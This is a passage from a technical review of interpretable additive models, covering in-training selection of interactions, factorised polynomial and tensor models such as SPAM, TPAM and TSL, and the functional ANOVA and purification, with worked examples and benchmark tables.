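A model can select its interactions during training, without a separate selection stage. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* does this with a fixed number of curves and surfaces. Each curve's network first receives a weighted mixture of all the features, and training adjusts the weights together with the rest of the network. Over the first 4,000 steps, a temperature setting falls from 1 to 0.01, which pushes the weights towards a single feature. The network then keeps the feature with the largest weight and continues training. A surface's network receives two such mixtures, so it can end up with any pair of features without scoring the other pairs.

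With 500 features there are 124,750 pairs. A neural additive model that included all of them would have about 850 million parameters, while a version with 500 curves and 500 surfaces has 7.5 million. The formula allows two surfaces to end up with the same pair, so the model may contain fewer distinct interactions than requested.

Selecting features during training usually worked better than selecting them beforehand by how informative each one is about the outcome. With 50 features on a dataset of small clothing images, accuracy was 82% with selection during training and 57% with selection beforehand. This is probably because neighbouring pixels get similar scores, so ranking pixels individually selects many that carry the same information. On another dataset, with 4,296 features, selection beforehand was more accurate, at 76.8% compared with 75.5%.

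Adding 500 surfaces to 500 curves raised accuracy on the clothing pictures from 86.0% to 89.5%. On two other datasets, the surfaces brought no real gain, and plain logistic regression beat every other model in the comparison.

### Several curves instead of a surface

Conditionally additive local models keep the plots one-dimensional. Instead of a surface for hour and working day, such a model has two curves for the hour, one for working days and one for days off. At 8 a.m. the hour contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* gives the fitting procedure:

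1. Train an accurate black-box model, by default XGBoost.
2. Vary one feature at a time in many cases and record how the black-box prediction responds. If the response differs between cases, the feature interacts with others.
3. For such a feature, grow a small decision tree that splits the cases on the other features, into regions where the responses are more alike.
4. Keep a tree only if it helps an additive approximation explain at least one more percentage point of the variance in the black-box predictions.
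5. Fit one curve per region to the original data.

The fourth step removes duplicates. When hour and working day interact, the effect of each depends on the other, so each gets a tree that splits on the other, but one tree is enough to express the interaction.

By default, the trees have at most two levels, which allows four curves per feature and interactions among three features. In a simulated example where the shape of one feature's curve depended on the signs of two others, the conditional model explained 99% of the variance, compared with 71% for a model with pairwise interactions and 48% for a model with only main effects.

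The plots need careful reading because a feature's curve may not show its whole effect. In the bike model, temperature has one curve for night and another for day. Moving the hour from 6 to 7 a.m. therefore also changes the contribution of temperature, which the hour curve does not include. A dotted line on the plot marks this jump, which ranges from +36 to +334 rentals depending on the other features.

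On 24 real datasets, the paper counted a difference only when it exceeded the variation between five test splits:

| Conditional model compared with | Regression: better / level / worse | Classification: better / level / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting machine, main effects only | 8 / 6 / 0 | 3 / 7 / 0 |
| Boosting machine with pairs | 1 / 5 / 8 | 0 / 7 / 3 |

Avoiding surfaces therefore lowers accuracy on more than half of the regression datasets and three in ten of the classification datasets. Where XGBoost beat the main-effects model, the conditional model typically closed 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification. Adding a third level to the trees raised these figures to 49% and 41%, but roughly doubled the number of interactions in regression. The conditional model leaves a reader less to inspect, because it added about eight curves to the main-effects model, while the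 boosting machine added 14 or 15 surfaces. The conditional model took a median of 21 seconds to fit, compared with 4 for the boosting machine.

### Where selection goes wrong

FAST returns as many pairs as the user requests, even if fewer pairs interact. Each pair's score comes from the best of hundreds of possible cuts, and the top pair is then selected from hundreds of pairs, so in a small sample a chance pattern can easily rank first.

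Enouen and Liu calculated how much data it takes for including a real interaction to improve predictions rather than worsen them. In their simplified setting, each cell of the grid formed by the features' intervals must contain more cases than the ratio of noise variance to signal variance. If the noise variance is four times the signal variance and each feature has ten intervals, estimating a single-feature curve takes more than 40 cases, a pair more than 400 and a triple more than 4,000.

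Repeating the selection on different samples gives some idea of how far to trust it, although a method can make the same mistake each time. Jia and colleagues compared the eight interactions each method chose from a sample of 500 with the eight it chose from smaller samples. With a sample of 400, 60% of the interactions matched for FAST and 75% for TabDistill. The comparison may not be fair, because for TabDistill the paper also describes the sample size as the number of queries to the foundation model, not rows of data. The conditional models were fairly stable. Their developers refitted them on five overlapping parts of each dataset, and for 77% of features, all five fits agreed on whether the feature needed more than one curve.

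Heredity rules can exclude pairs of features that matter only together. Both switches on the staircase have flat main effects, so either rule would exclude the pair. A less extreme case is the simulated function x₁² + log|x₂| sin(πx₃/2), from the paper on conditional models. The main effect of x₂ is flat because positive and negative values of x₃ cancel out, but x₃ has a main effect, so weak heredity would admit the pair x₂ and x₃ while strong heredity would exclude it. A boosting machine with pairs, which applies neither rule, explained 97% of the variance, compared with 53% for main effects alone.

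Sparse interaction additive networks largely avoid this failure because of how they score single features. For features with two values, Enouen and Liu proved that a group's score includes the strength of every larger group that contains it. Each switch therefore gets a high score from the pair, and the pair remains a candidate. But the method also keeps all the smaller groups. A single three-way interaction brings in three pairs and three curves, so the model has seven functions where one would be enough. The proof also assumes exact values of the true function, while a trained network supplies only an approximation. If the network hasn't learned an interaction, the scores won't reflect it. TabDistill and the conditional models have the same limitation.

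Correlated features can also lead the selector to attribute a real interaction to the wrong features. Suppose that risk depends jointly on age and cancer, and that nearly all cancer patients take the same drug. The pair of age and drug then reduces the residuals almost as much as the pair of age and cancer, and chance may determine which ranks higher. According to the paper on conditional models, its trees may split on either feature in such a case. For the sparse additive model, Ravikumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough sample, the selected features will almost certainly be the right ones, provided that the relevant features cannot reproduce the irrelevant ones too closely. The permitted overlap shrinks as the number of relevant features grows, and with four it is half what it is with one.

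Perfect correlation between two features can hide their interaction completely. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, their product is x₁², which a curve in x₁ alone can express, so the residuals contain no sign of the interaction. This is a form of concurvity, in which other component functions can nearly reproduce one of the terms.

Measuring accuracy on held-out cases does not reveal a stand-in, because the drug and the disease occur together in those cases too. When the hospital changes the drug, the model wrongly applies the age pattern of patients without cancer to patients who have it.

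## Modelling every interaction at once with factorised weights

A model that includes every interaction needs a way to store them all, though it doesn't need a selector. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) gives the number of terms as one reason most additive models stop at pairs. Factorised models keep every group of features and compute the interaction weights from a much smaller set of numbers.

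### The polynomial and its weight tensors

The idea is easiest to follow for a polynomial, where each term is a weight times a product of features. Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, start from a polynomial of order k:

P(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₗxᵢxⱼxₗ + … up to products of k features

The weights of single features form a list, those of pairs a square table and those of triples a cube. Arrays like these are called tensors. With n features, the tensor for order k has nᵏ entries, so 100 features need 10,000 entries for pairs and 1,000,000 for triples. Many entries are duplicates, because x₁x₂x₃ and x₃x₁x₂ are the same product. Merging the duplicates still leaves 171,700 distinct products at order 3, including those that repeat a feature, such as x₁²x₂.

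### A few directions in place of the tensor

SPAM, the scalable polynomial additive model of Dubey and colleagues, never stores these tensors. Suppose that the weight of every triple comes from one list u, with one number per feature, and one overall factor λ, so that wᵢⱼₗ = λuᵢuⱼuₗ. The sum over all million triples then collapses:

Σ λuᵢuⱼuₗxᵢxⱼxₗ = λ(Σ uᵢxᵢ)(Σ uⱼxⱼ)(Σ uₗxₗ) = λ(u·x)³

Here u·x is the weighted sum u₁x₁ + … + uₙxₙ. At order k, the same step gives λ(u·x)ᵏ. A single list u, called a direction, can produce only a narrow range of weights, but adding enough of these terms gives any symmetric tensor, meaning one whose entries don't depend on the order of the features. The tensor's rank is the smallest number of directions needed to produce it. Every polynomial can be written with symmetric weight tensors, because the weight of a product can be divided equally among its orderings.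 With 50 directions, the order-3 part for 100 features has 50 × 101 = 5,050 parameters instead of a million.

The product x₁x₂ shows why one direction may not be enough. The square λ(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)² contains λu₁²x₁² and λu₂²x₂², and setting both of these to zero also removes the product. Two directions are enough: λ = ½ with u = (1, 1)/√2, and λ = −½ with u = (1, −1)/√2. Then

½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁x₂

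For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5, this is 16 − 1 = 15. It is hard to tell from the two directions that they describe a single product. To read the model, one has to multiply out the squares, which gives each pair i and j a weight of 2Σλuᵢuⱼ, summed over the directions.

Rank is a poor guide to how many interactions a model contains. The square (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀)² has rank 1 although it contains all 4,950 pairs, while the sum x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₉₉x₁₀₀ has only 50 pairs but rank 100, because each product adds two separate directions. Factorising that sum takes 10,100 parameters, twice the 5,050 distinct entries in the full table of pairs. Factorisation therefore suits data with many related interactions, but selecting individual interactions is better when there are only a few unrelated ones.

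SPAM learns the directions and their factors by gradient descent, as a neural network learns its weights. Dubey and colleagues state that this training problem is convex, so any minimum is the best one, if the data and parameters are all non-negative. This fails in a small example with one feature fixed at 1 and a target of 0. The term λu² equals the target at λ = 0, u = 1 and at λ = 1, u = 0, but it equals 0.125 halfway between them, where a convex loss would also be zero. Non-negative parameters would also exclude the product x₁x₂, which needs a negative λ. Dubey and colleagues found that training without the restriction performed about as well in practice.

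### Repeated features and rescaling

The powers include products of a feature with itself. For example, (u·x)² contains u₁²x₁², which depends on x₁ alone, so the order-2 part of SPAM includes single-feature effects as well as pairwise ones. The two squares cancel in the example above, but they usually won't in a trained model, so the full effect of one feature is spread over several orders.

If features lie between 0 and 1, their products also shrink as the order rises. For example, 0.5 × 0.6 is 0.3, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.125. Dubey and colleagues correct this by geometric rescaling, which replaces each feature in the order-k part with its k-th root and keeps its sign. The pair 0.5 and 0.6 then contributes in proportion to √(0.5 × 0.6), about 0.55, which is between the two values.

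Rescaling also limits which functions the model can express. The square of √x₁ is x₁, so for a non-negative feature the repeated term at order 2 is a straight line, just like the order-1 term. A weight of 0.5 on x₁ at order 1 therefore gives the same predictions as 0.3 at order 1 and 0.2 at order 2. Roots and powers cancel in this way at every order, so the rescaled model cannot express x₁². Dubey and colleagues proved that factorised polynomials can approximate any continuous function, but their proof applies to ordinary powers, not to the rescaled version.

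### Shared directions and learned curves

A model that chooses among several classes needs one score per class. Learning separate directions for each class would multiply the number of parameters, so SPAM shares the directions across classes at order 2 and above, and gives each class its own factors λ. For 200 bird species, 278 features and 800 directions, sharing reduces an order-2 model from 44.7 million parameters to about 438,000. All species must then use the same combinations of features, although each can weight them differently.

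The neural variant of SPAM replaces the roots with learned curves, using one small network per feature at each order. The contribution of a pair is then a weight times fᵢ(xᵢ)fⱼ(xⱼ). This removes the straight-line restriction, but a feature still has the same curve in all its interactions of a given order. If the model paired age with both cancer and blood pressure, the two interactions would have the same shape in age and could differ only in size and sign. Giving each feature several networks, and therefore several curves, relaxes this restriction.

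### SPAM's accuracy by order

Dubey and colleagues reported these results in 2022, before the foundation models that now lead on tabular data:

| Model | House prices (error) | Credit risk (AUC) | Forest type (accuracy) | Bird species (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.7354 | 0.7909 | 0.7254 | 0.7451 |
| SPAM, order 2 | 0.6474 | 0.7940 | 0.7732 | 0.7786 |
| SPAM, order 3 | 0.6410 | 0.7945 | 0.8066 | 0.7741 |
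| Neural SPAM, order 2 | 0.4914 | 0.8011 | 0.7770 | 0.7762 |
| Neural SPAM, order 3 | 0.4865 | 0.8024 | 0.8857 | 0.7753 |
| XGBoost | 0.4428 | 0.7925 | 0.8860 | 0.7186 |
| Neural network | 0.5014 | 0.7936 | 0.9694 | 0.7684 |

For house prices, learned curves matter far more than the interaction order, which is consistent with the rescaled model's inability to fit curves. In the bird task, a convolutional network first predicts attributes such as wing colour from a photograph, and the models in the table classify the bird from those attributes. Most of these attributes are either present or absent, so learned curves add little.

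Order 2 falls far short on CoverType, the forest-type dataset, where neural SPAM reached 0.777 and an ordinary neural network reached 0.969. Dubey and colleagues concluded that their models were underfitting. Using eight curves per feature instead of one raised the order-3 model's score from 0.886 to 0.941. A neural additive model with eight networks per feature but no interactions reached only 0.755.

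The shortfall at order 2 is more likely due to the factorised form than to the restriction to pairs. Neural SPAM has to make each surface by multiplying one curve per feature, while the order-2 neural basis model of Radenovic and colleagues builds its surfaces from shared two-input shapes. That model is also restricted to pairs and scored 0.891, so the restriction cannot explain most of the shortfall.

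SPAM's clearest advantage is on data with very many features. On the collection of news articles, whose word features form 10.7 billion pairs, SPAM reached an accuracy of 0.847 at order 2 and 0.852 at order 3, compared with 0.849 for a neural network. On nine other datasets, the better of the two order-2 SPAM models usually outperformed earlier additive models, but XGBoost did better than both on six.

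A model that keeps every interaction is hard to read in full, since the 278 bird attributes form 38,503 pairs. A penalty on the entries of the directions can set many pair weights to zero, and Dubey and colleagues found that 6% of the pairs were enough for competitive accuracy. That is still about 2,300 pairs, so an explanation can show only the largest interactions.

### How many directions are enough

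In the worst case, the number of directions needed grows as a power of the number of features. Dubey and colleagues therefore assume spectral decay: when the directions of the best polynomial are ranked by importance, their factors shrink at least as fast as

|λⱼ| ≤ C₁ exp(−C₂ jᵞ)

where j is the position in the ranking and C₁, C₂ and γ are constants. Under this assumption, they bound how much worse SPAM's expected error can be than that of the best polynomial of the same order. One part of the bound grows with the square root of the number of directions, because there is more to estimate, and shrinks as the number of training cases rises. Another part covers the directions left out, and falls exponentially as more are included. A third depends only on the number of cases and the confidence required. If the assumption holds, the number of directions needs to grow only about as fast as a power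 of the logarithm of the number of features.

They tested the assumption on an order-2 model trained on the bird data and estimated C₁ = 0.54, C₂ = 0.006 and γ = 3. With these values, the tenth factor can be at most 0.0013. This is weak support, because the assumption is about the best possible polynomial, not a fitted model. SPAM also already works well on the bird data, so CoverType would have been a harder test.

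*tensorFM* (Mazzetto, Khalili and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which interactions have no such regularity. Its model extends the factorisation machine, a method for categorical data that gives each possible value a short vector and computes the weight of a pair from the two vectors. tensorFM also learns how strongly each group of columns interacts, and factorises those strengths. The simulated data had three columns with 20 possible values each, and each of the 8,000 combinations had a random label. With a million cases, or about 125 per combination, a lookup table would be almost perfect, but tensorFM reached an AUC of 0.704 and an ordinary factorisation machine 0.661.

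The gains from higher orders were also small on real data, which are more regular than a random table. For predicting clicks in the Criteo advertising data, Mazzetto and colleagues report an AUC of 0.794 for logistic regression, 0.804 for the factorisation machine and 0.809 for the best tensorFM. On Avazu, a second advertising dataset, an older higher-order factorisation machine scored slightly higher than tensorFM, with 0.779 against 0.778.

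### Leaving out repeated features

A different calculation sums over all groups of distinct features without listing them. For pairs, square the sum of the features, subtract the sum of their squares, and halve the result. For 2, 3 and 4, this gives (81 − 29)/2 = 26, which equals 2×3 + 2×4 + 3×4. Newton's identities extend this to any order. If eₘ is the sum of products over all groups of m distinct features, and pᵢ is the sum of the features' i-th powers, then

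eₘ = (1/m)(eₘ₋₁p₁ − eₘ₋₂p₂ + eₘ₋₃p₃ − …), with e₀ = 1

In the example, e₃ = (26×9 − 9×29 + 99)/3 = 24, which is 2×3×4. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of features, not the number of groups. The shortcut works only if the weight of every group is a product of one number per feature, or a sum of a few such products. tensorFM learns more general weights and keeps groups that repeat a feature.

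*Higher-order Neural Additive Models* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2022) applies these identities to neural additive models. Each feature's network outputs a vector instead of a single number. The model multiplies the vectors of different features position by position, uses the identities to sum the products over all groups of features, and applies a final set of weights.

The model excludes repeated features because they make explanations hard to read. In a comparison model that kept them, being a smoker contributed positively to predicted medical costs at order 1, while "smoker squared" contributed negatively. Squaring a yes-or-no feature has no useful meaning, so a reader has to add the two contributions to see how smoking affects the prediction. Removing repeated features did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

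| Model | Bike rentals (R²) | House prices (R²) | Song year (R²) | Credit risk (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural additive, order 1 | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.276 | 0.783 |
| Higher-order, order 2 | 0.925 | 0.810 | 0.320 | 0.782 |
| Higher-order, order 3 | 0.952 | 0.804 | 0.327 | 0.782 |
| Higher-order, order 4 | 0.952 | 0.805 | 0.326 | 0.780 |
| XGBoost | 0.948 | 0.825 | 0.297 | 0.767 |

R² is the share of variance explained. Pairs produce nearly all the improvement, and only bike rentals gain much from triples. Purification is the step that moves lower-order effects out of an interaction. Kim and colleagues say their interactions don't need it, but this doesn't follow, because an interaction that repeats no feature can still contain lower-order effects. For example, (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) multiplies out to x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ + 1, which contains an effect of each feature alone.

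*Additive Approximations in High Dimensional Nonparametric Regression via the SALSA* (Kandasamy and Yu, 2016) applies the same identities to kernel ridge regression, which gives each training case a weight and predicts a new case from its similarities to all of them. SALSA multiplies the similarities on each feature in a group, then adds these products over every group of a chosen size. The model has one weight per training case, however many groups there are, and users can still compute the component function of any one group from those weights. However, training compares every case with every other, so 100,000 cases require about 10 billion similarities.

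Limiting the order can greatly reduce how much data the method needs. Kandasamy and Yu derived rates at which the error falls as cases are added, assuming the true function is additive and has no interactions above the chosen order. For 20 features and a moderately smooth function (smoothness 2 in their notation), halving the error bound takes about 2.8 times as many cases at order 2, compared with 64 times as many without a limit on the order. The order-2 bound is also multiplied by 20⁴ = 160,000, so it is of little use for small samples. Kandasamy and Yu recommend low orders when data are scarce and higher orders as the sample grows. They describe SALSA as competitive with 21 other methods on 15 real datasets.

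Splines can use the same shortcut. A standard spline surface for a pair of features multiplies every basic shape for one by every basic shape for the other. With 100 features and 10 shapes each, all the pairs together need 495,000 coefficients, and all the triples need 162 million. Rügamer (2024), in *Scalable Higher-Order Tensor Product Spline Models*, instead gives each feature a small number of curves, such as 15, and multiplies the corresponding curves of different features. That takes 15,000 coefficients for the pairs and another 15,000 for the triples. The usual penalty on bending applies to each curve.

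In simulations, the factorised surfaces approached the accuracy of full spline surfaces as the number of curves rose. The results on real data, given as mean squared error, are harder to interpret:

| Dataset | Spline curves only | Factorised, pairs | Factorised, triples | Boosted curves only | Boosted curves and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 9.768 | 6.100 | 6.127 | 6.280 | 6.292 |
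| Diabetes | 142.1 | 57.12 | 63.65 | 55.18 | 55.16 |
| Building energy | 3.409 | 3.137 | 3.183 | 3.780 | 3.759 |
| Yacht resistance | 3.027 | 2.401 | 1.743 | 1.532 | 1.504 |

The first model's poor fit, rather than interactions in the data, explains why the diabetes error falls by more than half when interactions are added in the first three columns of results. Boosting, which adds curves one at a time and stops early, had a slightly lower error than the models with interactions, without using any. A poor first fit also explains the gain for yacht resistance and most of the gain for concrete. Rügamer concludes that choosing among features could improve the factorised model, but notes that this is difficult because all the interactions share the same curves.

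### Images and other arrays

A small colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 features. SPAM treats them as one long list. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Tensor Polynomial Additive Model*, argue that flattening an image this way destroys its spatial structure, and propose a model, TPAM, that keeps the original shape. It has four variants:

- T-TPAM replaces each direction u with an array U of the same shape as the image. It multiplies U and the image entry by entry, adds up the results, and raises the sum to the power k.
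- V-TPAM builds each array U from one vector for rows, one for columns and one for colours. A direction then takes 32 + 32 + 3 = 67 numbers instead of 3,072.
- PT-TPAM uses a small array, such as 8 × 8 pixels, and moves it across the image with the same weights at every position, as a convolutional network does. A final linear layer combines the results.
- MPT-TPAM trains patches of several sizes together, including one as large as the whole image.

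The test sets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes) and STL-10 (96 × 96-pixel photographs). Accuracies are percentages.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Parameters for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92.6 | 36.4 | 30.7 | 0.03 million |
| SPAM, order 1 | 92.0 | 40.2 | 30.9 | 1.54 million |
| SPAM, order 2 | 96.1 | 45.3 | 32.0 | 1.54 million |
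| V-TPAM, order 1 | 96.7 | 42.5 | 42.3 | 0.03 million |
| V-TPAM, order 2 | 98.0 | 52.0 | 46.1 | 0.03 million |
| T-TPAM, order 2 | 98.3 | 54.0 | 46.5 | 1.54 million |
| PT-TPAM, order 2 | 98.5 | 65.8 | 60.0 | 0.94 million |
| MPT-TPAM, order 2 | 98.7 | 66.2 | 60.6 | 2.48 million |
| Ordinary neural network | 98.0 | 59.6 | 35.8 | 4.21 million |
| Best black-box result | 99.9 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 23.00 million |

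Chen and colleagues attribute TPAM's lead over SPAM to the preserved shape, but that cannot explain T-TPAM's results. Multiplying two arrays entry by entry and adding up the products gives the same number whether or not the arrays are flattened first. T-TPAM and SPAM of the same order and rank can therefore express the same functions, and the table lists the same number of parameters for both on CIFAR-10. The gap of almost nine points must come from differences in settings or training. There is a similar doubt about V-TPAM at order 1, which is a linear model with extra restrictions yet beats the plain linear model by four points on MNIST.

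The patches change the model, because they reuse weights across the image and limit interactions to nearby pixels. They account for the largest gain, about 12 points on CIFAR-10. Raising the order from 2 to 4 helped less, improving PT-TPAM from 65.4% to 69.0% in a test with 200 directions. The paper says this test used MNIST, but the scores match those for CIFAR-10.

In 2024, even with patches, TPAM was 33 points behind the best black-box result on CIFAR-10 and 37 behind on STL-10. Convolutional networks apply many layers in sequence, so they can combine edges into parts and parts into objects. TPAM has a single layer of products whose inputs are raw pixels.

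### Multiplying curves instead of adding them

Tensor Separation Learning (TSL) gives up the list of separate interactions. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, build the prediction from stages, each of which is one product minus another:

λ₊ m₊₁(x₁) m₊₂(x₂) … m₊ₙ(xₙ) − λ₋ m₋₁(x₁) m₋₂(x₂) … m₋ₙ(xₙ)

Every m is a positive curve of one feature, so raising it always increases the size of its product. Since a product can involve every feature, a TSL model may contain interactions of any order. Training fits the first stage to the outcomes and each later stage to the residuals. Within a stage, it repeatedly splits one feature's range in two and adjusts the curves on either side of the split. After each stage, it readjusts all the factors λ together.

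Liu and Hiabu claim that first-order plots reconstruct the fitted model up to constant factors. These plots are partial dependence curves, which show the average prediction when one feature is set to a given value in every case and the other features keep their own values. In a single product, averaging over the other features only multiplies m₁(x₁) by a constant, so the plot for x₁ has the same shape as m₁. Multiplying the plots for all the features and rescaling by one constant recovers the whole product.

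This requires a separate set of plots for each product. Eight features need 32 curves with two stages and 160 with ten. An ordinary plot of the whole model can still hide an effect. In a simulation by Liu and Hiabu, the outcome was x₁²x₂(1 + x₃) plus noise, where x₃ averaged −1. The positive and negative effects of x₁ cancelled out, so its overall plot was nearly flat for every model, including TSL. The separate curves showed the quadratic effect.

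The curves of one stage can also be misleading when read without those of the next. In a two-stage model of California house prices, the first stage has peaks at the longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco and at the latitude of the Bay Area. Because this stage multiplies the longitude and latitude curves, it also predicts high prices in the inland desert where the longitude of Los Angeles crosses the latitude of the Bay Area, an error that the second stage subtracts.

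The curves are not unique either. If the data cover only some combinations of features, different sets of curves can give identical predictions for every combination in the data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always both negative or both positive. Over negative values, doubling the curve for x₁ and halving the curve for x₂ changes both plots but no predictions for the data. Liu and Hiabu also found that repeated fits of the same stage to noisy data can produce different curves, and their training procedure averages only the fits that resemble a reference fit.

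They compared TSL with other models on 27 regression datasets, using one training-test split for each. Among the interpretable models, TSL and the explainable boosting machine were each best on 5 datasets, and an older model that also multiplies curves was best on 13. On California house prices, the typical error was $54,558 for TSL with up to two stages and $49,376 with up to ten, compared with $48,866 for the explainable boosting machine and $44,971 for XGBoost.

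## Splitting a function uniquely into main effects and interactions

Like the staircase light, most functions with interactions can be split into terms in more than one way. Take the product f = x₁x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the two are independent. Measured from zero, the product is a single interaction, with a constant of zero and no main effects. Measured from the features' averages, which are both ½, it has terms of every kind:

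x₁x₂ = ¼ + ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₂ − ½) + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

The constant is now ¼. Each main effect is +¼ when its feature is 1 and −¼ when the feature is 0. The interaction is +¼ when the features are equal and −¼ when they differ.

Splitting the same function differently can reverse the direction of a main effect. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, give the example x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, which equals −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2). The main effect of x₁ is increasing in the first form and decreasing in the second.

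The ambiguity has also misled research on interactions. Wright, Ziegler and König tested random forests (large collections of decision trees) on simulated genetic data, and the forests appeared to be poor at learning interactions. One simulated outcome, labelled "interaction only", was the product of two genetic markers, and another, labelled "synergistic", was that product plus both markers. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* applies one splitting rule to both outcomes and finds that their interactions are equally strong, and that the "interaction only" outcome also has main effects, a third as large as those of the "synergistic" one. The results therefore suggest that random forests find an interaction more easily when its features also have strong main effects.

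### The functional ANOVA conditions

Functional ANOVA, short for functional analysis of variance, fixes the split by making every term except the constant average to zero. For independent features, the conditions are:

1. The constant is the average of the function.
2. Each main effect averages to zero over its feature.
3. Each interaction averages to zero over any one of its features, whatever the values of the others.

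A table for two features must therefore average to zero along every row and every column, not just overall.

Only one set of terms meets these conditions. Averaging the function over all the features leaves only the constant. Averaging over every feature except x₁ leaves the constant plus the main effect of x₁, so subtracting the constant gives that main effect. The interaction of x₁ and x₂ follows in the same way:

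f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = E[f | x₁, x₂] − E[f | x₁] − E[f | x₂] + E[f]

Here E[f | x₁] is the average of f over cases with that value of x₁. For the product with both features at 1, the formula gives 1 − ½ − ½ + ¼ = ¼, as before.

Correlation breaks this calculation. If x₂ tends to be high when x₁ is high, averaging over cases with a given x₁ no longer removes the main effect of x₂. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace the solution to the statistician Charles Stone, who worked with a weaker condition in 1994. Giles Hooker restated it in 2007 as an optimisation problem: find the terms whose sum comes closest to f, subject to

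E[fᵤ(xᵤ) g(xᵥ)] = 0

for every smaller group v inside u and every function g of the features in v. The average E now uses the joint distribution of the features, so it takes account of which values occur together. In words, an interaction must be uncorrelated with anything that fewer of its own features could express. For a pair, this means that every row and column of the table averages to zero when each cell counts in proportion to its probability. Terms that do not contain one another, such as two main effects, may still be correlated. When the features are independent, Hooker's conditions give the same terms as the three conditions above.

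Correlation between the two features changes the interaction, even though the function is still their product. Suppose each equal pair, (0, 0) and (1, 1), has probability 0.4 and each unequal pair has probability 0.1. Every row and column contains one pair of each kind, so an interaction of a on equal pairs must be −4a on unequal ones to average to zero. The constant and the main effects cancel in f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), which is 1 for the product and 10a for the interaction, so a = 0.1. The interaction is therefore 0.1 on equal pairs and −0.4 on unequal ones. The main effects are still ±0.25, and the constant rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

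*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for features that take a limited number of values. For two yes-or-no features, the interaction in each cell is a constant divided by the cell's probability, with opposite signs for equal and unequal pairs. The constant here is 0.04, so the interaction has size 0.04/0.4 = 0.1 in cells with probability 0.4 and 0.04/0.1 = 0.4 in cells with probability 0.1. Hooker's conditions make an interaction largest where cases are rarest. If each unequal pair had a probability of 0.001, the interaction would be about −0.499 on those pairs and 0.001 on the others, so the features would appear not to interact in almost every case.

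The terms are unique only if every combination of feature values can occur. Ferrere and colleagues give the example of sign(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃), where x₃ always equals x₂. Their algorithm processes x₂ before x₃ and, as in backfitting, gives the whole effect to the feature that comes first. x₃ therefore gets no effect, even though the formula uses both features.

### Reference inputs, marginal averages and conditional averages

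Many explanation methods build their terms from the predictions a model would make from only some of the features. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, compare three ways of filling in the rest:

- A fixed reference input supplies the same values every time, such as all zeros.
- Marginal averages take the missing values from all the cases in the data and average the resulting predictions. They ignore any dependence between the missing features and the known ones.
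- Conditional averages use only cases that share the known values.

The term for a group of features is the prediction from that group minus all the terms for smaller groups inside it. Applied to x₁x₂ with the correlated features above, the methods give these terms:

| Split | Constant | Main effect at 0 / at 1 | Interaction, both 0 | Interaction, unequal | Interaction, both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
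| Reference input (0, 0) | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reference input (½, ½) | 0.25 | −0.25 / +0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal averages | 0.40 | −0.40 / +0.10 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Conditional averages | 0.40 | −0.40 / +0.40 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Hooker's conditions | 0.40 | −0.25 / +0.25 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.10 |

In every row, the constant, two main effects and interaction add up to the same predictions. If the features were independent, all the rows except the one for (0, 0) would be identical. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that marginal and conditional averages always agree for independent features. These averages also match a reference input at the feature averages if the function is linear in each feature when the others stay fixed, as x₁x₂ is.

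When features are correlated, splitting a function by conditional averages can assign an effect to a feature the function does not use. For example, if f = x₁ and f averages 0.8 when x₂ is 1 and 0.2 when x₂ is 0, the split contains a main effect of ±0.3 for x₂ and an interaction that cancels it exactly. Under Hooker's conditions, x₂ has no effect and the pair has no interaction.

Marginal averages avoid this error, but they include predictions for combinations of feature values that rarely or never occur. For example, a model might have to predict the risk for a small child with an 80-year-old's blood pressure. No training case constrains that prediction, but it still counts towards the average. Fixed reference inputs have the same problem because they also combine values from different cases.

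### Purification

Most fitted models do not satisfy the functional ANOVA conditions. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* gives an algorithm that converts a model built from trees, whose curves and surfaces are already tables of numbers. For a pair of features:

1. Average each row of the table, weighting the cells by their probabilities and dividing by the row's total probability.
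2. Subtract the average from every cell in the row, and add it to the main effect of the row's feature at that value.
3. Do the same for each column.
4. Repeat until every row and column averages to zero.
5. Subtract each main effect's average from that main effect and add it to the constant.

Predictions stay the same at every step because every amount subtracted from one term is added to another. The paper's printed formula leaves out the division in step 1, although the proof includes it. Without the division, one pass would remove only part of each row's average.

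For the product with independent features, the row for x₁ = 0 averages 0 and the row for x₁ = 1 averages ½. Subtracting these averages leaves 0 and 0 in the first row and −½ and ½ in the second. The columns now average −¼ and ¼, and subtracting those leaves the interaction, with values of ±¼. Every row and column then averages zero, so one round is enough.

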